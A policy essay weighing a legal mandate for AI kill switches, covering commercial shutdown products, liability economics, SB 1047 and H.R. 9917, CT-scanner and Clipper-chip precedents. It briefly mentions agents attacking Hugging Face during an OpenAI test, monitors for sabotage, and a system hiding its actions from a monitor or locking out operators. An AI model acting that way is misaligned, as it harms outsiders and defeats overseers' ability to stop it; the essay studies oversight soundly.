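Companies already sell kill switches, which partly supports Beall. MuleSoft, a Salesforce business, makes software that sits between a company's AI agents and the models they use. When it announced Agent Kill Switch, it used the enabling argument as a sales pitch, saying the "real bottleneck" for businesses was a lack of controls that would let their security and operations staff approve an agent for real work. MuleSoft spent money on the product, so it presumably expects demand, but it named no customer that had deployed an agent because of the switch.

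Customers could use the product from 31 August, according to MuleSoft's *Agent Fabric Release Notes* (2026). MuleSoft's instructions, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describe a narrower product than the announcement does.

| | Announcement | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| What an operator can stop | A request, a session, an agent or a whole company account | Individual agents |
| How it stops them | Revokes the agent's tokens and blocks its credentials | Blocks the agent's access to models behind a protected gateway |
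| Whether the operator can undo it | Yes | Yes |

The switch works only on gateways that customers manage themselves, and only after they have set it up for each model connection. Another program flags suspicious behaviour, and a person then decides whether to block the agent. An agent that could reach a model by some other route would keep running.

Other companies have similar products. The login-management company Okta made Universal Logout generally available on 30 April, and Forkast describes it as a functional kill switch for AI agents.

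The leading developers have also acted voluntarily. OpenAI uses its 30-minute pause rule and still aims to make shutdown fully automatic. Anthropic has concentrated on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage, according to Axios. Its system can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert staff. METR spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic has fixed. Both companies could drop these practices at any time, unless they include them in the safety frameworks that California requires them to publish and follow.

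Many businesses that use agents seem to have weaker controls. TechInformed's *A CISO's guide to the AI agents containment gap* reports that six in ten organisations in a survey could not quickly terminate a misbehaving agent, although more than half had invested in monitoring. IDC (2026), a market research company, reports that 35% cannot shut down a rogue agent at all. Surveys like these often come from companies that sell the missing controls, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. A business whose agent only drafts advertisements may also have good reason not to buy a kill switch.

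If the surveys are even roughly right, the federal bill targets the wrong companies. It would cover a few large developers that can already stop their own servers, but few of the businesses that can't stop their agents.

### When other people bear the damage

A company that cares only about profit will build a switch if:

share of the damage it pays for × expected damage prevented > cost of the switch

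In the earlier example, a switch cost $35,000 and cut a fault's damage from $10 million to $100,000. The table shows how much of the damage the company would have to pay for before the switch was worth buying.

| Chance of a fault | Expected damage prevented | Share at which the switch pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $49,500 | 71% |
| 1% | $99,000 | 35% |
| 5% | $495,000 | 7% |

A company will buy the switch when a fault is fairly likely, even if outsiders bear most of the damage. But if a fault is rare and the company pays for half of the damage, it will go without, although the switch is still worth more than it costs once outsiders' losses are counted. Harm to outsiders is therefore the strongest argument for a legal requirement when faults are rare and severe. The attack on Hugging Face harmed an outsider, since Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and could not have insisted on better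 controls beforehand.

Opponents of a mandate can reply that courts should make the company pay for the damage. If it had to cover all of it, the switch would be worth buying in every row of the table, and the company could still choose a cheaper safeguard that worked equally well. Some evidence suggests that liability encourages invention. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) cites a study of large American manufacturers in the 1980s, in which those with higher liability insurance costs tended to spend more on research. It also cites Galasso and Luo's own finding that medical-device patents fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims. But liability can also drive companies out of a market, as it did with some suppliers of materials for medical implants.

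Liability works poorly when the damage exceeds the company's assets. A start-up with $5 million that causes $10 billion of damage can pay for only 0.05% of it. Insurance could cover more, and an insurer could insist on a tested switch, but a company with few assets to protect has little reason to buy insurance. A law could require companies to buy it, but that would be another mandate.

Victims must also prove who harmed them. Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* describes machine-learning algorithms as opaque. Even OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, and an outsider might never have found out who was responsible.

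### Racing ahead of careful rivals

A switch that lets customers stop their own agents is a selling point. But a developer also needs to monitor its tests and track every research copy of a model, and customers rarely see this work. The monitoring also takes computing power, so a rival that skipped it could release its model sooner. Even if Beall is right about the switches that customers use, developers still have a reason to neglect the ones that protect everyone else.

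A mandate would remove this advantage among the companies it covered. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 did something similar for air brakes by setting a deadline, which let each railway expect the others to fit them. A federal law would not bind foreign developers in the same way, so it could remove only part of the advantage.

Developers could instead agree on a voluntary standard, as sixteen did on broader safety promises in Seoul. But each company would gain most by breaking the standard while the others kept to it. Large customers could enforce it by refusing to buy from anyone who broke it. Enforcing it would be harder in a developer's private tests, where the July attack began.

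### Promises that buyers can't check

Suppose a working switch costs a seller $35,000 per customer and is worth $60,000 to the buyer. Every seller claims to have one, and the buyer thinks half are telling the truth. The buyer will then pay at most $30,000 extra, so an honest seller loses at least $5,000 on each sale and has a reason to stop building switches. If the buyer could trust a test, the honest seller could charge up to $60,000 and make a profit.

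This is the best answer to the dilemma because it explains how a mandate could help a product that customers already want. Buyers currently have little basis for judging a kill switch. TechTarget notes that AI kill switches have no overarching design standard.

However, the government doesn't have to provide the test. TechTarget recommends shutdown drills on working agents to measure how quickly an agent stops and check that it has lost its credentials. A large bank could require such a drill in its contract and refuse to pay if the switch failed. A small business probably couldn't, but it could rely on a certificate from an industry body or an independent tester. A government standard is most useful if the industry can't agree on one or if buyers don't trust testers paid by sellers.

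### Having a switch but not using it

A developer with a perfect switch may still hesitate to use it. Suppose a model earns $55 million a day and staff see a 2% chance of a fault that would do $50 billion of damage within a week. Pausing the model for that week would cost $385 million and prevent an expected loss of $1 billion. But if the developer expected to pay for only a fifth of the damage, its own expected loss would be $200 million, so it would make more money by keeping the model running.

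Developers can reduce this temptation by deciding in advance when they will stop, as OpenAI's rule does for severe alerts. A contract could also give an insurer or a major customer the right to demand a pause. With Agent Kill Switch, the business using an agent decides whether to block it, and that business doesn't bear the model developer's loss of revenue.

Liability could help too, since a court would probably be harder on a developer that ignored a clear warning and left a working switch unused. But this could also make developers wary of building a switch that might later count against them. Galasso and Luo (2023), in *Managing Medical Device Liability through Innovation*, advise device makers that safety features differ in how much customers will pay for them and in how well they protect against lawsuits. A kill switch could appeal to customers but protect poorly against lawsuits, or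 the reverse.

### What publicised accidents did for CT scanners

A CT (computed tomography) scanner combines X-rays from many angles into detailed images of the inside of the body. It gives a much higher dose of radiation than an ordinary X-ray. In October 2009 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned that a Los Angeles hospital had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose. The hospital had changed the scanner's settings without noticing the effect. *The New York Times* published more than 20 articles on medical radiation over the next two years.

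Galasso and Luo used these accidents to test whether fear alone leads companies to invent safer products. They compared patents in eight categories concerned with radiation safety with patents in 132 categories covering other features of the same kinds of machine, from 2005 to 2015. They then calculated:

(change in safety patents) − (change in other patents)

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a general boom in medical imaging. It assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, as they had before 2009.

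After the accidents, each safety category gained about 1.8 more patents a year than the method's prediction of 1.6. Galasso and Luo made similar comparisons for new products, use and equipment.

| Measure | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Radiation-safety patents | About +110% |
| Applications to sell new radiation-imaging devices | About +30% |
| High-radiation scans and similar procedures for Medicare patients | About −20% |
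| Hospitals and clinics replacing or upgrading CT scanners | About +25% |

The increase in patents was smaller but still substantial, between 36% and 87%, when measured against other kinds of medical device. The device applications support the same conclusion, because their growth came from products whose summaries mentioned radiation dose.

Manufacturers also went beyond what regulators suggested. They revived a 1970s method of building images, which could cut the dose by up to 90%. The method had been too slow for ordinary use, so faster computers may also have helped revive it. Before the accidents, doctors had mainly asked for clearer images, and one industry insider told Galasso and Luo that controlling the dose had been a secondary concern. This is good evidence that customers' fears can lead to safety inventions without a mandate.

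Government did more to promote the simpler features, which are closer to a kill switch. These included dose displays and alerts when a scan exceeded a set level. The FDA suggested such improvements in a letter to the manufacturers' trade association, which then wrote them into industry standards.

Hospitals were slow to adopt the 2013 version of the standard. In a survey of imaging managers in August 2015, reported by Imaging Technology News, 56% said their sites did not yet comply. By then Congress had passed a law cutting Medicare's payments for outpatient scans on non-compliant machines by 5% from 2016 and 15% from 2017, according to RSNA's *New MITA Standard Ensures Optimal Radiation Dose, Prevents Medicare Cuts*. About two-thirds of installed scanners already complied or needed only a software upgrade, according to Radiology Business' *Penalties Loom for a Third of Outpatient CT Installed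 Base*. Some hospitals had therefore probably put off a fairly easy upgrade. Demand was enough to get the safer technology invented, but Congress still saw a need to push hospitals to use it.

The study gives less support to the idea that safer products restore growth. High-radiation procedures had not recovered by 2017, even though safer scanners had been on sale for years. Some of the missing scans may have been unnecessary, so patients may not have lost much.

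The market for AI may respond less well to safety problems than the market for scanners. Hospitals have a strong reason to demand safe scanners because the patients they harm can sue them, but an AI agent can harm people who have no connection with its buyer. The scanner makers also improved their products after the FDA learned of about 385 overdosed patients. Waiting for an accident is much harder to defend if the first one could kill thousands.

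### A duty to show that the switch works

The mildest rule would only require developers to say whether they have a switch. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) proposed making developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control during a critical incident, without requiring them to be able to. The proposal also included annual outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law omitted the shutdown provision. Disclosure would have cost developers very little, but buyers could not have checked a developer's unsupported claim to have a switch.

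A duty to demonstrate a working shutdown would do more and still leave the design to the developer. An independent tester could choose the servers for a shutdown drill, time it and check for copies still running. Buyers would get a result they could trust, and rivals under the same duty could not gain by skipping the work. The duty would also apply to developers that expect other people to bear most of the damage. It could be limited to models that might seriously harm outsiders, since the worked example shows that a switch can cost more than it is worth when the danger is small.

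Governor Newsom's executive order of September 2026 came closest to proposing this rule alone. It asked experts to consider a switch alongside independent audits, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The November recommendations keep the idea of proof and add a state shutdown power, baseline standards for all AI developers, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to limit the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Legislators could adopt the duty to demonstrate a shutdown capability without the other measures.

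That would still leave the problem of a developer that won't use its switch. As a modest remedy, legislators could require the safety frameworks under SB 53 to state when a developer will stop a model, and let the state intervene only if the developer breaks its own rule.

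## The argument that a mandate slows development

Even a narrow duty to prove that a kill switch works would cost developers something. Opponents of mandates think the cost would be far larger than it looks. Their case, the burden argument, has five premises in its strongest form:

1. Compliance takes money and staff that developers would otherwise spend on better AI.
2. Vague triggers and large fines make developers more cautious than lawmakers intended.
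3. Developers of open-weight models can't shut down other people's copies, so a mandate will stop them from publishing.
4. Size thresholds discourage companies from growing.
5. Foreign rivals, above all in China, gain what American developers lose.

Opponents made most of these points in 2024 against SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Besides a shutdown clause, that bill required safety protocols, risk assessments and audits, so some of their objections have little to do with shutdown. H.R. 9917, the federal AI Kill Switch Act, is a better test of the argument because it deals almost entirely with shutdown.

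A mandate could be worthwhile even if all five premises are true. If it cost the industry $1 billion a year, it would pay for itself by cutting the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of something that has never happened, so people who think disaster is likely will accept burdens that others find absurd.

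### What compliance would cost

The most detailed objections to SB 1047 came from Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that managed investments in nearly 100 AI developers. In a letter to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, the firm argued that large software companies have "armies of lawyers" to handle new rules, while start-ups must hire expensive outside lawyers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, made a similar point about state AI laws in testimony to Congress (Thierer, 2025).

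Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. He added that the large developers had already promised to do the safety testing the bill required.

H.R. 9917 would cover even fewer companies at first, because it also requires $500 million of revenue from the technology in the previous year. OpenAI and Anthropic would easily qualify, and Google and Microsoft almost certainly would. Meta's status is less clear because it earns most of its money from advertising, and the bill doesn't explain how to calculate how much of that revenue comes from AI.

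The bill could also reach some young companies. Anysphere, founded in 2022, makes the coding tool Cursor, which has relied heavily on other developers' models. In November 2025 the company reported annualized revenue of more than $1 billion, so it could exceed the bill's revenue threshold for 2026. Anysphere could cut off its own users, but it couldn't shut down models that other developers run on their own servers. CISA, the agency that would write the rules, would have to decide whether cutting off users was enough.

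Neither supporters nor opponents appear to have published an estimate of what complying with H.R. 9917 would cost. Thierer cites two articles by the policy analyst Will Rinehart on the cost of AI legislation, but both appeared in 2025, before the bill existed.

Much of the basic capability to shut down a model already exists, as Anthropic showed when it shut down two models in June 2026. H.R. 9917 would also require finer controls, such as the ability to suspend a risky "use pattern" as well as a particular account, and these would cost more. Monitoring would probably cost the most because of the computing it uses, but the bill doesn't expressly require it. A developer might comply cheaply without gaining much safety, or spend heavily on controls the bill doesn't require.

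Smartphone apps provide some of the best evidence that compliance costs can suppress new products. The economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. They found that it led about a third of apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the law would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third.

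The economists had no good comparison group, because developers almost everywhere offer apps to Europeans. Other changes in the app market could therefore explain part of the fall. Their estimate of consumers' losses also leaves out the value of better privacy.

The study is a poor guide to what OpenAI or Google would do under H.R. 9917. The GDPR applied to hobbyists and tiny firms whose apps earned almost nothing, so even a small cost could be enough to make them give up. The study is much more relevant to what might happen if lawmakers extended a mandate to small developers. California's November recommendations include baseline standards for all AI developers, and the study is a good reason to keep those standards very light.

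### Vague rules and large fines

The fines in SB 1047 alarmed investors. According to the National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), a developer could have been fined up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million, excluding labour, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and then $30 million. The version of the bill that the association opposed also required developers to certify their safety assessments under penalty of perjury.

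Critics thought developers would struggle to know what the law expected. The bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, but Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill said only what this phrase did not mean. The firm predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the documents less useful. Daniel Jeffries, who ran an AI start-up, also worried about later changes, saying "Rules can change overnight" (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*).

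California's legislators addressed several of these complaints before they passed the bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that they removed the perjury penalty and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard that courts have interpreted for hundreds of years. They also barred the attorney general from suing a developer until serious harm had happened or was imminent. Anthropic had asked for this last change, and Brookings thinks it significantly weakened the bill's protection.

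The weakness of H.R. 9917 is its definition of an incident, which could include a system pursuing almost any unintended goal, though the bill doesn't require developers to certify that a model is safe or to pay victims. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier call the uncertainty in kill-switch proposals dangerous, and CyberScoop's opinion piece objects that this bill would leave too much to CISA. The timetable would add to the uncertainty. CISA would have 90 days to issue binding rules but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a system, so companies might have to comply three months before they saw the guidance.

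The maximum fine for defying an order is $20 million a day. After 25 days, the fines would total $500 million, a year's revenue for a company at the threshold. The table compares the fine with an assumed compliance cost of $20 million a year.

| Yearly revenue from covered AI | Compliance cost of $20 million | Maximum fine after 25 days |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 4% of revenue | 100% of revenue |
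| $2 billion | 1% | 25% |
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 2.5% |

The fine mainly gives a company at the threshold a reason to obey the order immediately, even if it thinks the order is a mistake. If it obeys, a week offline would cost it roughly $10 million in revenue.

These are the maximum fines under the bill. When setting the actual amount, CISA would have to consider how serious the violation was, how much the company was to blame, whether it had tried in good faith to comply and whether it had itself reported the violation.

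A more serious problem is that the bill could discourage companies from looking for incidents. A company would have to report any incident it found, including a system hiding its actions from a monitor. A company with many monitors will find more incidents than one with few, so the more careful company could face more government orders.

The bill partly guards against this. It excludes what companies find in structured tests, and it exempts their confidential reports from freedom-of-information laws. Andreessen Horowitz had complained that SB 1047 offered no such confidentiality. Congress could go further by promising not to fine a company for a violation it reported promptly and corrected.

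### The objection from open-weight developers

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made the best-known criticism of SB 1047's kill switch. Li (2024) argued in the *Fortune* essay *‘The Godmother of AI’* that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone might later delete. She wrote that students and academic researchers would suffer too because they depend on models that others publish. NetChoice, a technology trade group, said nobody would develop open-source AI because competitors could shut down their work.

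A developer can't delete copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded, and SB 1047 gave competitors no power to shut down anyone's model, so these fears are mistaken. The stronger objection is that a law might require developers to do something impossible. A company that couldn't comply after publishing a model would keep the model to itself.

For a time, Wiener's bill left some doubt about whether developers had to be able to shut down models they no longer controlled. An amendment of 20 June 2024 limited the shutdown duty to copies and modified versions "controlled by a developer", and on 1 July Wiener wrote that the duty did not apply once a model had left its developer's possession. But another part of the definition still referred to "a covered model" without that limit, and on 2 August Andreessen Horowitz argued that this included models beyond the developer's control.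 Brookings accepts that the wording could have caused confusion. The final amendments added the missing limit, so the clause no longer required developers to shut down models they did not control, which would have been impossible.

Other parts of SB 1047 could still have discouraged developers from publishing open models. In a letter posted by House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren warned that developers liable for other people's misuse would naturally stop releasing them. Brookings notes that people could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore have decided that publishing a dangerous model was careless, which would have given developers some reason to worry. Law professor Mark Lemley said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that compliance would remain a significant burden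 for open-source companies even after the amendments.

The medical implants that Galasso and Luo studied are a good precedent for Lofgren's reasoning. Around 1990, patients whose jaw implants had failed sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each one. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants added to suppliers' fears, and several large chemical companies stopped selling materials to implant makers. Galasso and Luo found that implant patents fell 35% relative to patents for other medical devices. The suppliers' own patenting of new materials hardly changed.

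The suppliers earned little from each implant and could lose a lot in court, so they left the market, and the companies that depended on them invented less. Similarly, a developer that publishes weights for free earns nothing directly from most users and could lose a lot from a single misuse. The implant study therefore supports Lofgren's objection to SB 1047. It gives much less support to objections to H.R. 9917, which creates no right for victims to sue.

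H.R. 9917 still leaves open whether the shutdown duty covers downloaded copies. Congress could settle this by using SB 1047's final wording. Otherwise, a large company might find it safest not to publish the weights of its most expensive models.

The bill would probably not cover smaller open models, because it applies only to systems developed with more than $100 million of computing. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, for example, took about 2.1 million chip-hours to train in 2025, worth perhaps $5 million. The bill also exempts organisations that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. That exemption answers much of Li's concern about universities. It also helps publicly funded and charitable research groups, which Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told Goldman that SB 1047 had overlooked.

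These exclusions remove much of the burden on open models, but they also remove the protection.

### Do size thresholds stop companies growing?

A threshold protects small companies until they approach it. Andreessen Horowitz argued that even early-stage AI start-ups often spent more than $100 million on training, and that the number of models subject to SB 1047 would at least triple within a year. It compared the bill's computing threshold to 1990s export controls on "supercomputers", which would have covered today's smartphones.

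The comparison is a good criticism of a threshold that counts only computer operations. According to Brookings, California added the $100 million condition partly because cheaper computing would otherwise bring smaller companies under the law. But H.R. 9917 measures computing only in dollars, so as prices fall, a developer will be able to build an equally dangerous system for less than $100 million and not be covered.

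When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he raised the related objection that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered (Michigan Public, 2024). CyberScoop's opinion piece likewise calls revenue and computing power poor measures of danger. If they are right, raising the thresholds to exempt small companies will also exempt some dangerous models.

The best evidence that thresholds discourage growth comes from France, where companies with 50 or more employees must meet many extra requirements, such as setting up a works council. Using official records on French companies and their patents, Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found that companies just below 50 employees were less likely to patent than the pattern among smaller firms would suggest. They also found that most companies invented more when foreign demand for their products grew,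 but those just below the threshold responded much less.

A company near the threshold has less reason to invent something that would make it grow, because growth would bring new costs. Using a model of the whole economy, the economists estimated that the rules acted like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduced total innovation by a little over 5%. The loss came from minor improvements rather than major inventions.

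A threshold of $500 million in revenue would create the same incentive, but it would matter less. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year and a company keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of revenue. It would need another $50 million in revenue to cover that cost. A company growing by 5% a year would take about two years to add that much and might prefer to stay below the threshold, while one that doubled its revenue every year would take about seven weeks. Successful AI companies have grown more like the second, and OpenAI and Anthropic passed $500 million long ago.

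France also has thousands of companies near 50 employees, but very few AI companies are near $500 million, so the French estimate of a 5% loss shouldn't be applied to H.R. 9917. The incentive would matter more if CISA used its yearly revisions to lower the threshold.

Opponents also argue that regulation protects the largest companies from competition. Frazier (2025), in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, warns that early rules may entrench existing companies, which can best afford to comply. This is a strong objection to rules that apply to every company, but a rule that applies only to the largest gives their smaller rivals an advantage.

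The large firms could still benefit if they gained influence over the regulator. A letter to the speaker of California's Assembly, posted by House Science Committee Democrats, raised this concern about SB 1047. H.R. 9917 would give large companies a yearly chance to persuade CISA to change which companies the law covers, and they might ask it to include their smaller competitors.

### Competition with China

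Andreessen Horowitz set up a campaign website that said SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Thierer also describes AI as a race with China and thinks conflicting state laws would hold America back. Frazier adds that falling behind would be dangerous because the country needs leading AI to defend itself against cyberattacks and deepfakes.

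How much a mandate would help Chinese developers depends on how much it would delay American ones. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead. If it had to postpone one release by two weeks to build the required controls, that would be a one-time loss of about 8% of its lead. If compliance permanently slowed its research by 2%, it would lose about a week every year. A permanent slowdown would do more damage in the long run, and constant monitoring is more likely to cause one than a shutdown command is.

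Accidents cause delays too, as OpenAI's pause in training after the July attack showed. Controls that prevented one such accident could save more time than they took to build. A developer that expected to avoid accidents might not build them voluntarily for this reason, but the time saved does offset some of the delay a mandate would cause the country.

China's rules may slow its developers, but they mainly concern unlawful content and are not evidence that China would match an American shutdown mandate.

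H.R. 9917 doesn't limit its duties to American companies, and it would let CISA investigate abroad where other laws allowed. In practice it would miss many Chinese developers, because some publish their weights and earn little from selling access, and some train their models cheaply. DeepSeek said the final training run for its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. CISA would also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets.

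Foreign customers' fear that the US government will order a shutdown could cost American companies more than compliance would. But that fear is about the government's authority to order a shutdown, and requiring companies to maintain a kill switch would not create that authority. The same fear would apply to any American developer that could already shut down its own servers.

The government of almost any country can cite competition as a reason not to act. Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The systems feared in Britain were "created in the US". If every government waits for its strongest competitor to act first, none will require a switch. The United States has less reason than Britain to wait, because its companies build many of the systems that other countries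 fear.

Developers could also leave a place that regulates them. Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047 would drive companies out of California, and noted that Apple and Meta had already withheld some AI products from the EU over its regulations. Wiener replied that moving would achieve nothing, since the bill applied to any developer doing business in California. A federal law would be harder to escape, because a company would have to give up its American customers. But the European examples show that companies sometimes withhold products when they are unsure how the rules apply, which is a good reason to settle the definitions in H.R. 9917 before it takes effect.

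### The alternatives to a narrow mandate

The burden of a federal law also depends on what lawmakers would do without it. Thierer wants Congress to override state rules on frontier models and leave their safety to federal agencies. Frazier has drafted a federal law that would suspend most state rules on AI development for three years. Both object chiefly to separate state rules, so a single federal shutdown requirement would avoid part of their criticism.

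However, H.R. 9917 doesn't override state shutdown laws, so developers could still face more than one rule. If California adopted its November recommendations, a developer might have to pass separate state and federal tests. Congress could avoid this duplication by accepting a state test that met the federal standard.

Public opinion could also lead to much stricter laws. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September 2026 poll in which half of American adults said AI development should pause. Wiener warned in 2024 that the industry could lose its "license to experiment" if public trust collapsed. A narrow mandate might reduce demand for a pause, and it would slow developers far less than a pause would. But lawmakers could pass the mandate and then add licensing and other restrictions, so developers can't count on it as a substitute for stricter laws.

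Frazier's most useful suggestion is to treat new AI rules as experiments, with clear goals, measured results and an expiry date, because laws are hard to repeal. H.R. 9917 would make CISA revise its definitions every year but has no expiry date. Congress could have the mandate expire after three years and require companies to report what they spent on it, whether it delayed any releases and how often they used their switches. Lawmakers would then have a cost estimate, which they lack now, when deciding whether to renew the mandate.

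## Two earlier disputes over built-in switches: the Clipper chip and the smartphone

A mandate could also make AI less secure, because a control that lets a developer shut down a model might let an attacker do the same. The CyberScoop opinion piece calls kill switches a "backdoor", a weakness engineers build in on purpose, and predicts that attackers will usually beat the people defending the switch. If banks, power grids and water systems came to rely on AI agents, whoever gained control of the switch could take them offline.

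In *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece of July 2026, a group of lawyers and technologists argue that a kill switch won't fix the problem its supporters worry about and will create new dangers for infrastructure. They prefer rigorous testing, secure design and resilience. They imagine a rogue AI that disables air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators. This example is a good argument against a switch that relies on the same passwords as the AI, but a weaker one against a switch outside the AI's reach, such as a cloud provider's power to disconnect the servers.

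The general worry is reasonable, because an attacker could steal the login details of someone allowed to use the switch, or send the developer a forged government order. If the switch worked automatically, the attacker could set it off by making harmless agents look dangerous. A hostile state might do this during a crisis, when its target most needed AI for cyber defence.

### How the Clipper chip worked

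The CyberScoop piece's main evidence is the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in April 1993. The chip, designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), encrypted phone calls so that only someone with the right key could understand them, but it also gave the government a way to listen. Each call had its own session key, and each chip had a permanent "unit key". Two federal agencies were each to hold half of every unit key.

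At the start of a call, the chip sent a Law Enforcement Access Field of 128 bits, containing:

- the chip's serial number (32 bits);
- the session key, encrypted with the unit key (80 bits);
- a checksum, a short number for checking that the field was valid (16 bits).

The chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" common to all such chips. To listen to a call, police would intercept it, decrypt the field and read the serial number. With legal authority, they could then get both halves of the unit key from the agencies and use them to recover the session key. To stop people from leaving out the field, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid one.

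Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, showed how to cheat this check. Matt Blaze was a researcher at AT&T, and the NSA had given him a prototype card that used the same system for computer data. The receiving chip didn't know the sender's unit key, so it couldn't tell whether the field contained the right session key. It could test only the checksum, which had 2^16, or 65,536, possible values. A random string of 128 bits therefore had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. Blaze's card took 0.038 seconds to test each string:

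65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes

A sender could find a fake field in about 42 minutes on average, or in under 45 seconds with 60 cards. The receiving chip would accept it, but police would find only random bits where the session key should have been. The delay was too long for most phone calls but acceptable for email or stored files. Two people who both wanted to cheat could omit the field.

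### What the flaw did and didn't do

Blaze wrote in his paper that none of his methods would "permit an attacker to discover the contents of encrypted traffic", which contradicts CyberScoop's claim that the flaw "let unauthorized parties exploit that same backdoor". The methods let users keep the government out, which Blaze noted made their messages more secure in one sense. The government quoted him in its own defence in NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, released in June 1994.

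The same mistake appears in Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, by Luke O'Grady. O'Grady probably also wrote the CyberScoop piece, which mentions its author's earlier critique of the act and describes Clipper in nearly the same words.

A later attack did put innocent people at risk. Frankel and Yung, in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, experimented with two Clipper chips in 1995 and found that a criminal could copy the access field from a conversation with an honest person and attach it to another conversation. Police who intercepted the second conversation would find the honest person's serial number and ask the agencies for that person's key. They could then read the private messages of someone who had nothing to do with the crime, though even this attack gave the criminal no access to them.

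Outsiders could have done much more damage by stealing the government's collection of keys, which Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, calls "a very attractive target". The danger of storing so many keys together is a sound security objection to Clipper, but it is separate from the 1994 flaw.

One repair Blaze discussed was for a chip to disable itself after receiving too many invalid fields. But an attacker could then disable someone else's chip by sending it junk. An automatic AI kill switch could have the same weakness if outsiders could trigger its alarms.

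### Why Clipper failed in the market

AT&T was the only company to produce a full product with the Clipper chip. In 1992 it had announced a telephone device with ordinary encryption. The government feared that criminals would use it, so it persuaded AT&T to replace the encryption with Clipper and agreed to buy a large number of the new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each.

Other buyers had little reason to want one. Software could increasingly encrypt messages at almost no extra cost, whereas Clipper required a special chip. Customers also had to trust a secret cipher and a government that held their keys. Criminals could use something else. Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed even without the flaw he found.

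Clipper was voluntary, so its failure is weak evidence of how companies respond to a mandate. The government did pressure manufacturers by requiring the same kind of licence to export other strong encryption as to export weapons. By the end of the decade it had given up and relaxed those rules.

The feared loss of evidence was also slow to appear. Blaze reports that police met encryption in only six of 3,194 legal wiretaps in 2010, and that it never prevented them from getting the evidence. They could often find an unencrypted copy on a computer. An official trying to stop a dangerous AI model might not have such an easy alternative.

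### How far the comparison applies to AI

The CyberScoop piece concedes that Clipper threatened the secrecy of messages, whereas a kill switch threatens the availability of AI systems. If someone steals a key and reads old messages, nobody can make them secret again, and the victim may never find out. A misused kill switch causes an obvious outage that lasts until the developer restarts the model, though the outage could still kill people if a hospital had no fallback.

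A developer that hosts its own model can already turn it off, as Anthropic did in June 2026. An attacker who gained full control of a developer's servers could also stop its models today. H.R. 9917 would leave the controls with the company, so it would not create anything like Clipper's government store of keys.

A mandate could still increase the danger by making a shutdown easier. Suppose stopping a model now takes several engineers with separate logins, and the company replaces this process with a single command to meet a legal deadline. An attacker would then need to steal only one login.

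The company could require two people to approve a shutdown, but they might be hard to reach. Suppose three employees each have a 1% chance a year of having their login details stolen and are unreachable 5% of the time. The table assumes these events are independent.

| Who can order a shutdown | Yearly chance that an attacker can | Chance that nobody can in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | About 3% | About 0.01% |
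| Any two of the three together | About 0.03% | About 0.7% |

Requiring two people makes misuse about a hundred times less likely and still leaves the switch available more than 99% of the time. The actual reduction in misuse would be smaller if one attack could steal several logins. Even so, the security objection is a better reason to protect the switch carefully than to go without one.

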